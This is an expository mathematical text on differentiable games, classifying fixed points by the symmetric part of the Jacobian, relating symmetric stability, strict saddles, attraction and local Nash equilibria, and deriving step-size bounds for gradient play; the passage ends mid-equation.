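# Stable fixed points, strict saddles and local Nash equilibria in differentiable games

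## Differentiable games and their fixed points

A differentiable game has several players, each of whom adjusts their own numbers to lower their own loss. The losses are smooth functions, and each may depend on every player's numbers. The players might be two people heating adjoining rooms, or two neural networks in training. Smoothness is useful because a player can use derivatives to see which small changes would help. A player with a finite list of actions may have to try every one to find the best, as Fridovich-Keil points out in *Smooth Game Theory* (2024).

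A fixed point of such a game is a setting of all the numbers at which every player's gradient is zero. Players who follow their gradients stay at a fixed point once they reach it, and if their learning converges, it converges to one. Some fixed points attract play that starts nearby and others repel it, and at some of them a player could still do better by changing only their own numbers. Distinguishing these cases requires second derivatives, and the easiest place to start is a game with one player.

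### One loss

Take a single loss ℓ(w), where w is a list of d parameters. Gradient descent repeats the step w ← w − α∇ℓ(w), with a small positive step size α, and it stops moving wherever the gradient ∇ℓ is zero. Suppose w* is such a point, and move away from it by a small displacement z. The loss becomes approximately

ℓ(w* + z) ≈ ℓ(w*) + ½ zᵀHz,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so H is symmetric. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches or flips, and the stretch factors, its eigenvalues, are real numbers.

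The loss curves upwards along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue and downwards along one with a negative eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues are positive, w* is a local minimum. If all are negative, it is a local maximum, and if there are some of each, it is a saddle, like the origin for x² − y². If any eigenvalue is zero, the second derivatives may not determine which kind of point w* is. For example, x⁴, −x⁴ and x³ all have zero first and second derivatives at the origin, which is a minimum of x⁴, a maximum of −x⁴ and neither for x³. This is why Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, require an invertible matrix (one with no zero eigenvalue) before drawing any conclusion from second derivatives.

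The same eigenvalues also determine how gradient descent behaves near w*. Close to w* the gradient is roughly Hz, so each step multiplies the part of z along an eigenvector by 1 − αλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. For small α, this shrinks the displacement when λ is positive and enlarges it when λ is negative. So with one loss and an invertible Hessian, three properties hold exactly when all the eigenvalues are positive: the loss curves upwards in every direction, descent from nearby converges to w*, and no small change to w* lowers the loss. With several losses, some of these properties can hold without the others.

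### Several losses

Now let there be n players. Player i controls a block wᵢ of the joint parameter vector w = (w₁, …, wₙ) and wants to lower a loss ℓᵢ(w), which is twice continuously differentiable in all of w. That is the whole definition, essentially as Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, gave it. It drops two familiar assumptions of classical game theory: the parameters need not be probabilities, and a loss need not be convex, even in the player's own parameters. (Much of game theory also has players maximise payoffs. A loss is a payoff with its sign reversed, so those results carry over once the signs have changed.)

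Each player differentiates their own loss with respect to their own block and ignores the rest. Stacking these gradients gives the simultaneous gradient,

ξ(w) = (∇₁ℓ₁, …, ∇ₙℓₙ),

where ∇ᵢ means the gradient with respect to wᵢ. Gradient play is the rule w ← w − αξ(w): all players step downhill at once, each treating the others' current parameters as given. A fixed point is a w with ξ(w) = 0, and the name fits because the step then returns w unchanged. Players may also use different step sizes. That never moves a fixed point, but it can change whether play converges to it, as Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues note in *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026), so equal steps are the standard case.

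Gradient play has the same update rule as gradient descent, but the vector ξ it uses is not, in general, the gradient of any function. Suppose two players have one parameter each, x and y, and losses ℓ₁ = xy and ℓ₂ = −xy. Then ξ = (y, −x). If ξ were the gradient of a function φ, differentiating its first component with respect to y and its second with respect to x would give the same mixed second derivative of φ. The results are 1 and −1, so no such φ exists.

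In this example, which Letcher and colleagues worked through in 2018, the origin is the only fixed point. Neither player can do better there by moving alone, because ℓ₁ is zero for every x when y = 0, and ℓ₂ is zero for every y when x = 0. Yet one step of gradient play with step size α takes (x, y) to (x − αy, y + αx), which multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + α². The players therefore move farther away at every step, whatever the step size. With α = 0.1, after a hundred steps they have circled the origin more than once and are about 1.6 times as far from it as when they began.

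### The Jacobian and what it does near a fixed point

The Jacobian J, the derivative of ξ with respect to w, replaces the Hessian. For two players, J has four blocks. In the table, ∇ᵢⱼ means differentiating first by wᵢ and then by wⱼ.

| | differentiated by w₁ | differentiated by w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| player 1's gradient | ∇₁₁ℓ₁ | ∇₁₂ℓ₁ |
| player 2's gradient | ∇₂₁ℓ₂ | ∇₂₂ℓ₂ |

The diagonal blocks, ∇₁₁ℓ₁ and ∇₂₂ℓ₂, are the own-curvature blocks. Each is the Hessian of one player's loss in that player's own parameters, and so is symmetric. The other two blocks describe the interaction between the players. ∇₁₂ℓ₁ measures how player 1's gradient changes with player 2's parameters, and ∇₂₁ℓ₂ measures the reverse. These two blocks come from different losses, so they need not be transposes of each other, and J is usually not symmetric. When J is symmetric everywhere, the game is a potential game,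 and gradient play descends one shared function. Some papers call J the "game Hessian" because, as *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (2021) explains, it generalises the Hessian of a single loss.

Linearisation works as before. Near a fixed point w*, with z = w − w*, the simultaneous gradient is approximately Jz, and gradient play becomes z ← (I − αJ)z, where I is the identity matrix. In the limit of very small steps, this is the differential equation dz/dt = −Jz. But J need not be symmetric, so it can have complex eigenvalues. These come in pairs p + iq and p − iq, and each pair corresponds to a plane of directions rather than a single line. In that plane, the displacement z rotates at a rate set by q while its size changes like e^(−pt), so play approaches the fixed point if p is positive and moves away if p is negative. For the game with losses xy and −xy, the eigenvalues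 are i and −i. Their real part is zero, so play traces circles in the limit of very small steps, but finite steps overshoot slightly each time and spiral outwards.

That game is linear, so Jz is exact. In a game with higher-order terms, an eigenvalue with zero real part would leave the stability of the fixed point undetermined, unless another eigenvalue had a negative real part, in which case play would move away from the fixed point.

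A matrix J is positive semidefinite if uᵀJu ≥ 0 for every vector u, and positive definite if the inequality is strict for every nonzero u. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it has no negative eigenvalues, but for other matrices positive semidefiniteness is a stronger condition. For example, both eigenvalues of J = [[1, 4], [0, 1]] are 1, but J is not positive semidefinite, because u = (1, −1) gives uᵀJu = 1 − 4 + 1 = −2.

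Under dz/dt = −Jz, half the squared distance from the fixed point changes at the rate −zᵀJz, so if J is positive semidefinite, the distance never increases. The eigenvalues of J instead determine whether play converges to the fixed point in the long run. In the example, play that starts at (1, −1) first moves away from the origin and then approaches it.

### A family of quadratic games

Most of what can happen at a fixed point already happens in one small family of games. Player 1 controls a number x, player 2 controls a number y, and the losses are

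ℓ₁ = (a/2)x² + bxy and ℓ₂ = (d/2)y² + cxy,

with four constants a, b, c and d. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, used this family to build some of their counterexamples. Differentiating ℓ₁ by x gives ax + by, and differentiating ℓ₂ by y gives cx + dy, so ξ = (ax + by, cx + dy). Differentiating once more gives

J = [[a, b], [c, d]],

the same matrix at every point. The constants a and d are the two players' own curvatures. The constant b is the pull of y on player 1's slope, and c is the pull of x on player 2's. Adding a term in y alone to ℓ₁ would change how well player 1 fares but not what player 1 does, since the derivative by x would not notice it. And any game between two one-parameter players has a Jacobian of this form at each of its fixed points, so the family covers them all as far as linearisation reaches.

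The eigenvalues of J are

λ = (a + d)/2 ± ½√((a − d)² + 4bc).

The eigenvalues are complex only if 4bc is less than −(a − d)², which requires b and c to have opposite signs. The players can therefore circle a fixed point only if their interests in each other's moves conflict. An example is the game with losses xy and −xy, where a = d = 0, b = 1 and c = −1.

The origin is always a fixed point, and it is the only one if J is invertible, that is, if ad ≠ bc. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Ratliff, Burden and Sastry, 2014) gives an example where J is not invertible. Betty and Sue occupy adjoining rooms and each pay for their own heating, while heat passes between the rooms. Their game has a = d = 1 and b = c = −1, so ad = bc, and the eigenvalues of J are 0 and 2. Every point with x = y is a fixed point, and at each of them either player would lose by moving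 alone. But any change to Betty's coupling constant, however small, eliminates all of these equilibria except the origin. A conclusion drawn at a point with a singular Jacobian may therefore fail when the game's parameters change slightly.

### Three questions about a fixed point

A fixed point is symmetric stable if J is invertible and its symmetric part, S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, is positive semidefinite, which is equivalent to uᵀJu ≥ 0 for all u. The literature on these games mostly calls such points "stable", which is unfortunate because elsewhere in mathematics that word usually describes how nearby trajectories behave.

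A fixed point is attracting if every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part, and gradient play with small equal steps then converges to it from nearby. If some eigenvalue has a negative real part, the point is a strict saddle. The origin of the game with losses xy and −xy is neither attracting in this sense nor a strict saddle.

A point is a local Nash equilibrium if no player can lower their own loss by making a small change to their own parameters while the other players' parameters stay fixed. The second-order test for this uses only the second derivatives of each player's loss with respect to that player's own parameters.

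In the quadratic family, the answers can differ because they depend on different combinations of the matrix entries. The symmetric part depends on a, d and b + c, the eigenvalues depend on a, d and bc, and whether the origin is a Nash equilibrium depends only on a and d. For example, with the matrix [[1, 4], [0, 1]], the origin is attracting and a Nash equilibrium but not symmetric stable, because b + c is large while bc is zero.

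### Where the questions come from

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, considered players who choose probabilities over finitely many strategies. One combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first gives that player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself. Nash proved that one always exists by applying a fixed-point theorem to the map from each combination to those that counter it. An equilibrium is therefore a fixed point of best responses, not of gradient steps. The proof does not describe how players would reach one.

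In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, Rosen (1965) proved that strictly concave games have a unique equilibrium. Rosen also gave differential equations for how the players' strategies change, and showed that they lead to the equilibrium from any starting point. When the game is written in terms of losses and the players are weighted equally, both results hold if the symmetric part S is positive definite everywhere.

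Work on games without convexity grew from 2013, when Ratliff, Burden and Sastry introduced the differential Nash equilibrium, a fixed point where the Hessian of each player's cost in that player's own variables is positive definite. They wanted, in part, a condition that was easier to check. The definition of a Nash equilibrium requires verifying an inequality over an open set, which they regard as generally intractable, while the second-order test needs derivatives at a single point.

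Machine learning researchers began studying the subject in earnest in 2018, largely because of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to tell them from real data. Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out that the losses in such games may not be convex in any player's parameters, so a Nash equilibrium need not exist. They classified fixed points by the symmetric part instead, and required the condition to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the fixed point. Later that year, Letcher and colleagues required it only at the fixed point itself, and *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) kept this weaker requirement. Mazumdar and colleagues asked whether every attracting point is a Nash equilibrium and whether every Nash equilibrium is attracting, neither of which is true for general games.

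## Classifying a fixed point by the symmetric part of the Jacobian

Near a fixed point, gradient play can take the players towards the point, away from it or around it. The Jacobian J mixes these movements together. Splitting J into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A separates them, because S governs the movement towards or away from the point and A the movement around it. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore classified fixed points by S, and later papers changed the details of their classification. In its current form, it takes six steps:

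1. Solve ξ(w) = 0 to find the fixed point.
2. Differentiate ξ to get J, and evaluate J at the fixed point.
3. Compute S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2.
4. Find the eigenvalues of S, which are real because S is symmetric.
5. Check that J is invertible, for instance by confirming that its determinant is not zero.
6. Find the eigenvalues of J, which may be complex, and note the signs of their real parts.

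A fixed point is symmetric stable if J is invertible and S has no negative eigenvalues, and strictly symmetric stable if every eigenvalue of S is positive. It is symmetric unstable if every eigenvalue of S is negative, and a strict saddle if some eigenvalue of J has a negative real part.

Take the losses ℓ₁ = x³/3 − xy and ℓ₂ = y²/2 + xy, where player 1 controls x and player 2 controls y. Then ξ = (x² − y, x + y), which is zero at (0, 0) and at (−1, 1). The Jacobian is J = [[2x, −1], [1, 1]], so S = [[2x, 0], [0, 1]] and A = [[0, −1], [1, 0]].

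At (0, 0), S has eigenvalues 0 and 1 and J has determinant 1, so the point is symmetric stable, but not strictly so. At (−1, 1), S has eigenvalues −2 and 1, so the point is neither symmetric stable nor symmetric unstable. This point is a strict saddle because the eigenvalues of J there are about 0.62 and −1.62.

The trace or determinant of J sometimes provides a shortcut for the sixth step. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is also the sum of the eigenvalues, so if it is negative, some eigenvalue has a negative real part. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. A complex pair p ± iq contributes the positive factor p² + q², so if the determinant is negative, some eigenvalue must be real and negative. At (−1, 1), the trace and determinant are both −1, and either is enough to identify a strict saddle.

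### Splitting the Jacobian

Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix in exactly one way. If J = S + A, then Jᵀ = S − A, and adding or subtracting these equations gives the formulas in step 3. The own-curvature blocks of J are symmetric, so they go entirely into S. The interaction between the players is split between S and A. For the quadratic family with J = [[a, b], [c, d]], the off-diagonal entries of S are both (b + c)/2, and those of A are (b − c)/2 and −(b − c)/2.

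The antisymmetric part makes no difference to the sign of uᵀJu. The number uᵀAu equals its own transpose, so

uᵀAu = uᵀAᵀu = −uᵀAu,

and only zero equals its own negative. It follows that

uᵀJu = uᵀSu + uᵀAu = uᵀSu

for every vector u. So J is positive semidefinite exactly when S has no negative eigenvalue, even though the eigenvalues of J itself may be quite different from those of S.

The equation uᵀAu = 0 also means that A sends every vector to one perpendicular to it. A therefore contributes only rotation to the linearised dynamics dz/dt = −Jz, as Vater, Foglia and colleagues (2025) explain in *A low-rank symplectic gradient adjustment method for computing Nash equilibria*. At each moment, the distance from the fixed point shrinks at a proportional rate of zᵀSz/‖z‖², which lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S. A negative rate means the distance is growing.

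### Five examples

The table classifies the origin in five games from the quadratic family.

| ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ | J | eigenvalues of S | eigenvalues of J | class of the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy and −xy | [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] | 0, 0 | i, −i | symmetric stable, not strictly |
| x²/2 + xy and y²/2 − xy | [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] | 1, 1 | 1 + i, 1 − i | strictly symmetric stable |
| xy and xy | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | strict saddle |
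| −x²/2 − xy and −y²/2 + xy | [[−1, −1], [1, −1]] | −1, −1 | −1 + i, −1 − i | symmetric unstable, also a strict saddle |
| x²/2 + 4xy and y²/2 | [[1, 4], [0, 1]] | 3, −1 | 1, 1 | none of the three |

In the game with losses xy and −xy, S is the zero matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, and J has determinant 1, so the origin just meets the conditions for symmetric stability. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives each player a little negative curvature, with losses −εx²/2 − xy and −εy²/2 + xy. S then has −ε as a double eigenvalue, and the origin is symmetric unstable for every positive ε. With a little positive curvature instead, it would be strictly symmetric stable. A point where S has a zero eigenvalue can therefore change class after a slight change to the losses, even if J is invertible.

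When both players have the loss xy, they can lower it without limit by moving x and y in opposite directions, which corresponds to the eigenvalue −1. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to moving x and y in the same direction, along which the loss curves upwards.

### Symmetric unstable points are strict saddles

The table lists one point as both symmetric unstable and a strict saddle. Every symmetric unstable point is a strict saddle, and no symmetric stable point is. The proof has to allow for complex eigenvectors, because J may have complex eigenvalues.

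Suppose that Jv = λv, and write v = p + iq, where p and q are real vectors. Let v* = pᵀ − iqᵀ be the conjugate transpose of v. Multiplying both sides of Jv = λv by v* gives

λ(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²) = pᵀJp + qᵀJq + i(pᵀJq − qᵀJp).

The real part of the right-hand side is pᵀJp + qᵀJq, and S can replace J in both terms. So

Re λ = (pᵀSp + qᵀSq) / (‖p‖² + ‖q‖²).

The real part of every eigenvalue of J therefore lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S. If all eigenvalues of S are negative, every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part, so the point is a strict saddle. If S has no negative eigenvalue, no eigenvalue of J has a negative real part, so the point cannot be a strict saddle. If all eigenvalues of S are positive, the point is attracting.

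In the appendix to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher and colleagues gave a one-line version of this proof for symmetric unstable points. Their conclusion is correct, but they wrote the ordinary transpose vᵀ where the argument needs the conjugate transpose v*, and vᵀv can be zero for a nonzero complex vector. For example, (1, i) is an eigenvector of [[−1, −1], [1, −1]], and 1² + i² = 0.

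*Differentiable Game Mechanics*, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, has the relationship backwards. In the version with the journal's page layout, Letcher and colleagues wrote that "Strict saddles are a subset of unstable fixed points". The game in which both players have the loss xy, which they discuss on the following page, is a counterexample because its origin is a strict saddle but S has a positive eigenvalue there. The opponent-shaping paper correctly states that unstable fixed points are a subset of strict saddles. Proving that an algorithm avoids symmetric unstable points is therefore weaker than proving that it avoids strict saddles, because many strict saddles are not symmetric unstable points.

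The meaning of "strict saddle" also varies between papers. Letcher and colleagues modelled their definition on one for single losses, and it requires only that at least one eigenvalue have a negative real part. Mazumdar and colleagues require at least one eigenvalue with a negative real part, at least one with a positive real part and none with a real part of zero. By their definition, a symmetric unstable point is never a strict saddle, since all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. Mazumdar and colleagues also call a fixed point a "saddle point" if the smallest real part among its eigenvalues is zero or negative. That includes the origin of the game with losses xy and −xy, which is symmetric stable.

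### How the definition changed

In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues defined a fixed point as stable if S is positive semidefinite throughout a neighbourhood of the point, and unstable if S is negative definite throughout a neighbourhood. They did not require J to be invertible. They considered fixed points where S meets neither condition beyond the scope of their paper.

If S is positive semidefinite near a fixed point, so are its diagonal blocks, which are the Hessians of each player's loss in that player's own parameters. Each loss is therefore convex in those parameters near the point. Each player's gradient is zero at the fixed point, so each player is at a local minimum, and every point that is stable under their condition is also a local Nash equilibrium.

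In the opponent-shaping paper, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues said they dropped the neighbourhood requirement because it made the definition more restrictive, none of their theoretical results needed it, and it weakened the analogy with the local minima that gradient descent can find. The change made no difference for unstable points, because second derivatives are continuous, so if S is negative definite at a point, it is also negative definite nearby.

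For stable points, the two definitions differ, as the game with losses x³/3 − xy and y²/2 + xy shows. The eigenvalues of S are 0 and 1 at the origin, but nearby they are 2x and 1, so one is negative when x < 0. The origin is therefore stable by the later definition but not by the original one. It is also not a local Nash equilibrium, since player 1 can lower its loss by making x slightly negative.

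Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, called a fixed point a "strict minimum" if S is positive definite there and a "strict maximum" if S is negative definite. Letcher chose "strict minimum" partly because "stable", in dynamical systems, usually covers the larger class of attracting points.

Several properties could generalise a maximum to games, and Letcher chose negative definiteness of S because it is the strongest. It implies that every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part and that every own-curvature block is negative definite, but neither of those properties implies that S is negative definite. The matrix [[−1, 2], [2, −1]] has own curvatures of −1, but S has an eigenvalue of 1. The eigenvalues of [[2, 4], [−4, −4]] both have a real part of −1, but S has an eigenvalue of 2. Since so few points qualify as strict maxima, avoiding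 them is a very weak requirement for an algorithm.

The semidefinite version is still used. Vater and colleagues apply it only to Nash equilibria, and call an equilibrium stable if J is invertible and positive semidefinite there. They add that "stable" describes the linearised dynamics and does not mean that the equilibrium would survive a change to the game.

### Why semidefinite, and why invertible

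With one player, J is the Hessian of a single loss, so it is symmetric. If J is also positive semidefinite and invertible, it is positive definite, since its eigenvalues are neither negative nor zero. The symmetric stable points are therefore exactly the local minima that the second-derivative test detects.

The single loss y², with parameters x and y, shows why the definition requires invertibility. Every point with y = 0 is a minimum, and the Hessian there, [[0, 0], [0, 2]], is positive semidefinite but singular. Gradient descent from (x₀, y₀), with a suitable step size, converges to (x₀, 0), because the x-component of the gradient is always zero. So even from a nearby start, it converges to the origin only if x₀ = 0, although the origin is a global minimum. Letcher and colleagues used this example to distinguish the minima one might ideally want from those to which gradient descent provably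 converges.

When J is invertible, a small nonzero displacement z from the fixed point makes ξ approximately Jz, which is also nonzero, so the fixed point is isolated. Invertibility also excludes some maxima that semidefiniteness alone would admit, such as the maximum of −x⁴ at x = 0. The original neighbourhood condition excluded this maximum too, because the second derivative is negative at every other point, but it admitted the minima of y².

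If S is positive definite, J is automatically invertible: if Ju were zero for some nonzero u, then uᵀSu = uᵀJu would be zero too. Step 5 therefore matters only when S has a zero eigenvalue. If S is positive semidefinite, J is singular only when S and A both send the same nonzero vector to zero. In the game with losses xy and −xy, S sends every vector to zero but A sends none of them there, so J is invertible. (The opponent-shaping paper does not always keep to the requirement: its "tandem" game, about two cyclists facing opposite ways, has a whole line of fixed points with singular Jacobians, which it nonetheless calls stable.)

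The same game is the main reason the definition does not require S to be positive definite. With several players, J can be invertible and positive semidefinite without being positive definite. A stricter definition would exclude the origin of this game, which Letcher and colleagues considered "certainly worthy of convergence".

They also argued that any condition weaker than semidefiniteness would be incorrect, because with a single loss, a fixed point that fails the condition is a strict saddle, and gradient descent almost always avoids strict saddles. But a single loss has a symmetric Hessian, so failing to be positive semidefinite is the same as having a negative eigenvalue. The argument therefore equally supports a weaker condition for games, that no eigenvalue of J has a negative real part. With several players, the two conditions differ, and the single-loss case cannot determine which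 one to adopt. Semidefiniteness does have a practical advantage, since it gives the inequality uᵀJu ≥ 0 for every u, which is convenient in convergence proofs.

### Points that belong to no class

In the last game in the table, J = [[1, 4], [0, 1]], and the origin is attracting but belongs to none of the three classes. It is neither symmetric stable nor symmetric unstable, because S = [[1, 2], [2, 1]] has eigenvalues of both signs. It is not a strict saddle, because J has no eigenvalue with a negative real part. The origin is still a nondegenerate fixed point, since J is invertible.

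To see how this can happen, keep S fixed and vary A. The matrix

J = [[1, 2 + k], [2 − k, 1]]

has the same symmetric part for every k, and its eigenvalues are 1 ± √(4 − k²). When k = 0, there is no antisymmetric part, and the eigenvalues are 3 and −1. As k grows, they move towards each other. The smaller one becomes positive when k passes √3, and at k = 2, which is the example above, they meet at 1. Beyond that they are complex, with a real part of 1. A strong enough rotation thus turns a strict saddle into an attracting point, because it keeps turning the players out of the direction in which S drives them away.

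Rotation cannot make a strictly symmetric stable point unstable, because the real parts of J's eigenvalues lie within the range of the eigenvalues of S. It also cannot stabilize a point where the trace of S is negative. A has zeros on its diagonal, so J has the same trace as S, and the point is a strict saddle whatever A is.

For two players with one parameter each and own curvatures of 1, the eigenvalues of S are 1 ± (b + c)/2 and those of J are 1 ± √(bc). The origin is symmetric stable if b + c lies between −2 and 2, except where J is singular. It is a strict saddle if bc is greater than 1. It belongs to no class if b + c is outside that range and bc is less than 1, which happens when one player's gradient responds strongly to the other's parameter but the response in the other direction is weak, absent or opposite in sign.

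In one of Letcher's counterexamples, J = [[−2, 4], [−4, 4]], so the eigenvalues of S are −2 and 4, while those of J are about 1 ± 2.65i. The origin is again attracting and unclassified, but here player 1's own curvature is negative, so player 1 could do better by moving alone. An unclassified point therefore may or may not be a Nash equilibrium. Some points with singular Jacobians are also unclassified, including the minima of y² and all the equilibria in Betty and Sue's heating game.

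Whether a point is symmetric stable can also depend on the units in which the players measure their losses. In the game with J = [[1, 4], [0, 1]], dividing player 1's loss by 5 doesn't change that player's preferences, but the first row of J becomes (0.2, 0.8). The eigenvalues of S become approximately 1.17 and 0.03, so the origin is now strictly symmetric stable. Rosen's 1965 results allow for this rescaling by giving each player a positive weight.

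Changing the units of the parameters doesn't change the signs of S's eigenvalues. If each player changes the coordinates of their own block, J at the fixed point becomes PᵀJP for some invertible matrix P. Since uᵀPᵀJPu = (Pu)ᵀJ(Pu), the new matrix is positive semidefinite, or negative definite, exactly when the old one was.

### Potential games

In a potential game, A is zero everywhere, so J equals S and is the Hessian of the shared function φ that gradient play descends. Every fixed point with an invertible Jacobian is therefore either strictly symmetric stable or a strict saddle, while one with a singular Jacobian may be neither.

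Players in a potential game can have opposed interests. Balduzzi and colleagues give the zero-sum example ℓ₁ = x² + y² and ℓ₂ = −(x² + y²). The y² term drops out of the first player's gradient and the x² term drops out of the second's, so ξ = (2x, −2y), which is the gradient of φ = x² − y².

Positive own curvature also does not guarantee that a fixed point of a potential game is a minimum of φ. In an example from Vater and colleagues, the losses are x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy, and the potential is φ = x² + y² + 3xy. Both own curvatures are 2, but J = [[2, 3], [3, 2]] has eigenvalues 5 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. φ decreases when x and y move equally far from the origin in opposite directions.

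Monderer and Shapley's 1996 definition is broader. It requires the gradient of φ to match each player's gradient only up to a positive factor, which can differ between players. The Jacobian of such a game need not be symmetric, but multiplying each loss by its player's factor makes it symmetric.

### Hamiltonian games

If S is zero everywhere, the game is what Balduzzi and colleagues call a Hamiltonian game. Each player's own-curvature block is then zero, so each loss is linear in that player's own parameters, apart from a term that does not involve them. The interactions between players are equal and opposite, so if a change in y raises the slope of player 1's loss in x, the same change in x lowers the slope of player 2's loss in y by the same amount.

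The name comes from classical mechanics, where a Hamiltonian is a function, usually the total energy, that stays constant as a system moves. In these games, the constant quantity is ½‖ξ‖², half the squared length of the simultaneous gradient. In any differentiable game, the gradient of ½‖ξ‖² with respect to w is Jᵀξ. If the players follow dw/dt = −ξ, the limit of gradient play with very small steps, then ½‖ξ‖² changes at the rate

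−ξᵀJᵀξ = −ξᵀSξ.

When S is zero everywhere, this rate is also zero, so the length of ξ never changes. That length is zero at a fixed point, so players who start anywhere else never converge to a fixed point. For the game with losses xy and −xy, ½‖ξ‖² is ½(x² + y²), which is constant on circles around the origin.

Every fixed point of a Hamiltonian game is symmetric stable if J is invertible. J is singular if the players have an odd total number d of parameters, because J = A and det A = det Aᵀ = det(−A) = (−1)ᵈ det A = −det A, so det A = 0. For example, a Hamiltonian game between three players with one parameter each has no symmetric stable points. With two players, J is also singular if they have different numbers of parameters.

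Hamiltonian games resemble zero-sum games, in which the losses always add up to zero. The two coincide when the losses have the form xᵀPy and xᵀQy, with no restrictions on the vectors x and y, because S is zero exactly when P + Q = 0, and so is the sum of the losses. In general, neither kind of game includes the other. The game with losses x(y − b) and −(x − a)y is Hamiltonian and has a fixed point at (a, b), but its losses add up to ay − bx. The game with losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²) is zero-sum, but it is a potential game, not a Hamiltonian one.

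In every two-player zero-sum game, as in Hamiltonian games, the interaction terms cancel in S. Only the own-curvature blocks remain, so a fixed point is symmetric stable exactly when both blocks are positive semidefinite and J is invertible. With more players, being zero-sum is no restriction. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that any game becomes zero-sum if we add a player whose loss is minus the sum of the others. If that player controls no parameters, ξ, J and S do not change.

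## Checking whether gradient descent converges to the point

The symmetric part S of the Jacobian J shows how the distance from a fixed point is changing at a given moment, but convergence depends on the eigenvalues of the whole of J and on the step size α. Gradient play that starts close enough to the point converges to it if every eigenvalue p + iq of J satisfies p > 0 and α < 2p/(p² + q²).

### The step-size bound

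One step of gradient play applies the map F(w) = w − αξ(w), which leaves a fixed point w* where it is. Ostrowski's theorem, which Letcher and colleagues used in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, covers any continuously differentiable map with a fixed point. If all eigenvalues of the map's derivative at w* lie strictly inside the unit circle of the complex plane, then repeated steps converge to w* from every starting point close enough to it. The convergence is at least linear, meaning that the error shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence. (Mazumdar and colleagues give only the slower rate of 1/t.)

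The derivative of F at w* is I − αJ. If p + iq is an eigenvalue of J, then 1 − αp − iαq is an eigenvalue of I − αJ, and its squared absolute value is

(1 − αp)² + α²q² = 1 − 2αp + α²(p² + q²).

This is less than 1 exactly when α(p² + q²) < 2p. If p is zero or negative, no positive α satisfies this inequality. If p is positive, the condition is α < 2p/(p² + q²), and α must satisfy it for every eigenvalue. A suitable step size therefore exists exactly when the point is attracting.

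When there are two players with one parameter each, the check doesn't require computing eigenvalues. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* that the trace and determinant of a 2×2 matrix determine its stability. If the players are minimizing losses, the point is attracting exactly when the trace and determinant are both positive.

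Letcher and colleagues tried gradient play on the losses ℓ₁ = x²/2 + 10xy and ℓ₂ = y²/2 − 10xy, for which J = [[1, 10], [−10, 1]]. The eigenvalues are 1 ± 10i, so the bound on α is 2/101, or about 0.0198. Without the interaction terms, it would be 2. In this game, I − αJ rotates every displacement and rescales it by the same factor, √((1 − α)² + 100α²), so we can easily predict the outcome of each run.

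| step size | factor per step | distance after 100 steps, relative to the start | published run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.61 | converges extremely slowly |
| 0.032 | 1.020 | 6.9 | diverges slowly |
| 0.1 | 1.345 | about 8 trillion | diverges rapidly |

The run would have been slow with any step size. The factor is smallest at α = p/(p² + q²) = 1/101, half the bound, where it is 0.995, so reducing the distance to a tenth of its initial value takes about 460 steps. For any complex pair, the best possible factor is |q|/√(p² + q²). This is close to 1 whenever the rotation is much stronger than the attraction, and converging faster then requires a different algorithm.

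Ostrowski's theorem doesn't specify how close to w* gradient descent must start. Letcher constructed games where S is positive definite at the only fixed point, yet the region from which gradient descent converges to it can be made arbitrarily small.

### Symmetric stable points that do not attract

The origin of the game with losses xy and −xy is symmetric stable, but p = 0 there, so no step size makes gradient descent converge to it. Shrinking the step size during play doesn't help, because a step of size α still multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + α²), which is greater than 1.

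Higher-order terms can make play converge in the limit of very small steps, but not for a fixed step size. Suppose player 1's loss is xy + x⁴/4 instead. The Jacobian at the origin is the same, but half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate −x⁴, so play with infinitesimal steps converges. With a small fixed step size α, play ends up circling the origin at a distance of about √(4α/3), which is 0.12 for α = 0.01.

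A zero eigenvalue of S does not always prevent convergence either. At the origin of the game with losses x³/3 − xy and y²/2 + xy, S has a zero eigenvalue, but the eigenvalues of J = [[0, −1], [1, 1]] are ½ ± (√3/2)i, so play converges for α < 1. Player 1's loss has no curvature in x at the origin, but the rotation keeps turning displacements in x into displacements in y, where the curvature of player 2's loss shrinks them.

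A symmetric stable point fails to attract only if J has a purely imaginary pair of eigenvalues. By the formula for Re λ in the previous section, S must then map both the real and imaginary parts of the eigenvector to zero. These two vectors span a plane with no curvature, in which play can rotate.

### Attracting points where the distance first grows

If S is positive definite and its smallest eigenvalue is σ, the distance falls at every moment under dz/dt = −Jz, at least as fast as e^(−σt). For finite steps,

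‖z − αJz‖² = ‖z‖² − 2αzᵀSz + α²‖Jz‖²,

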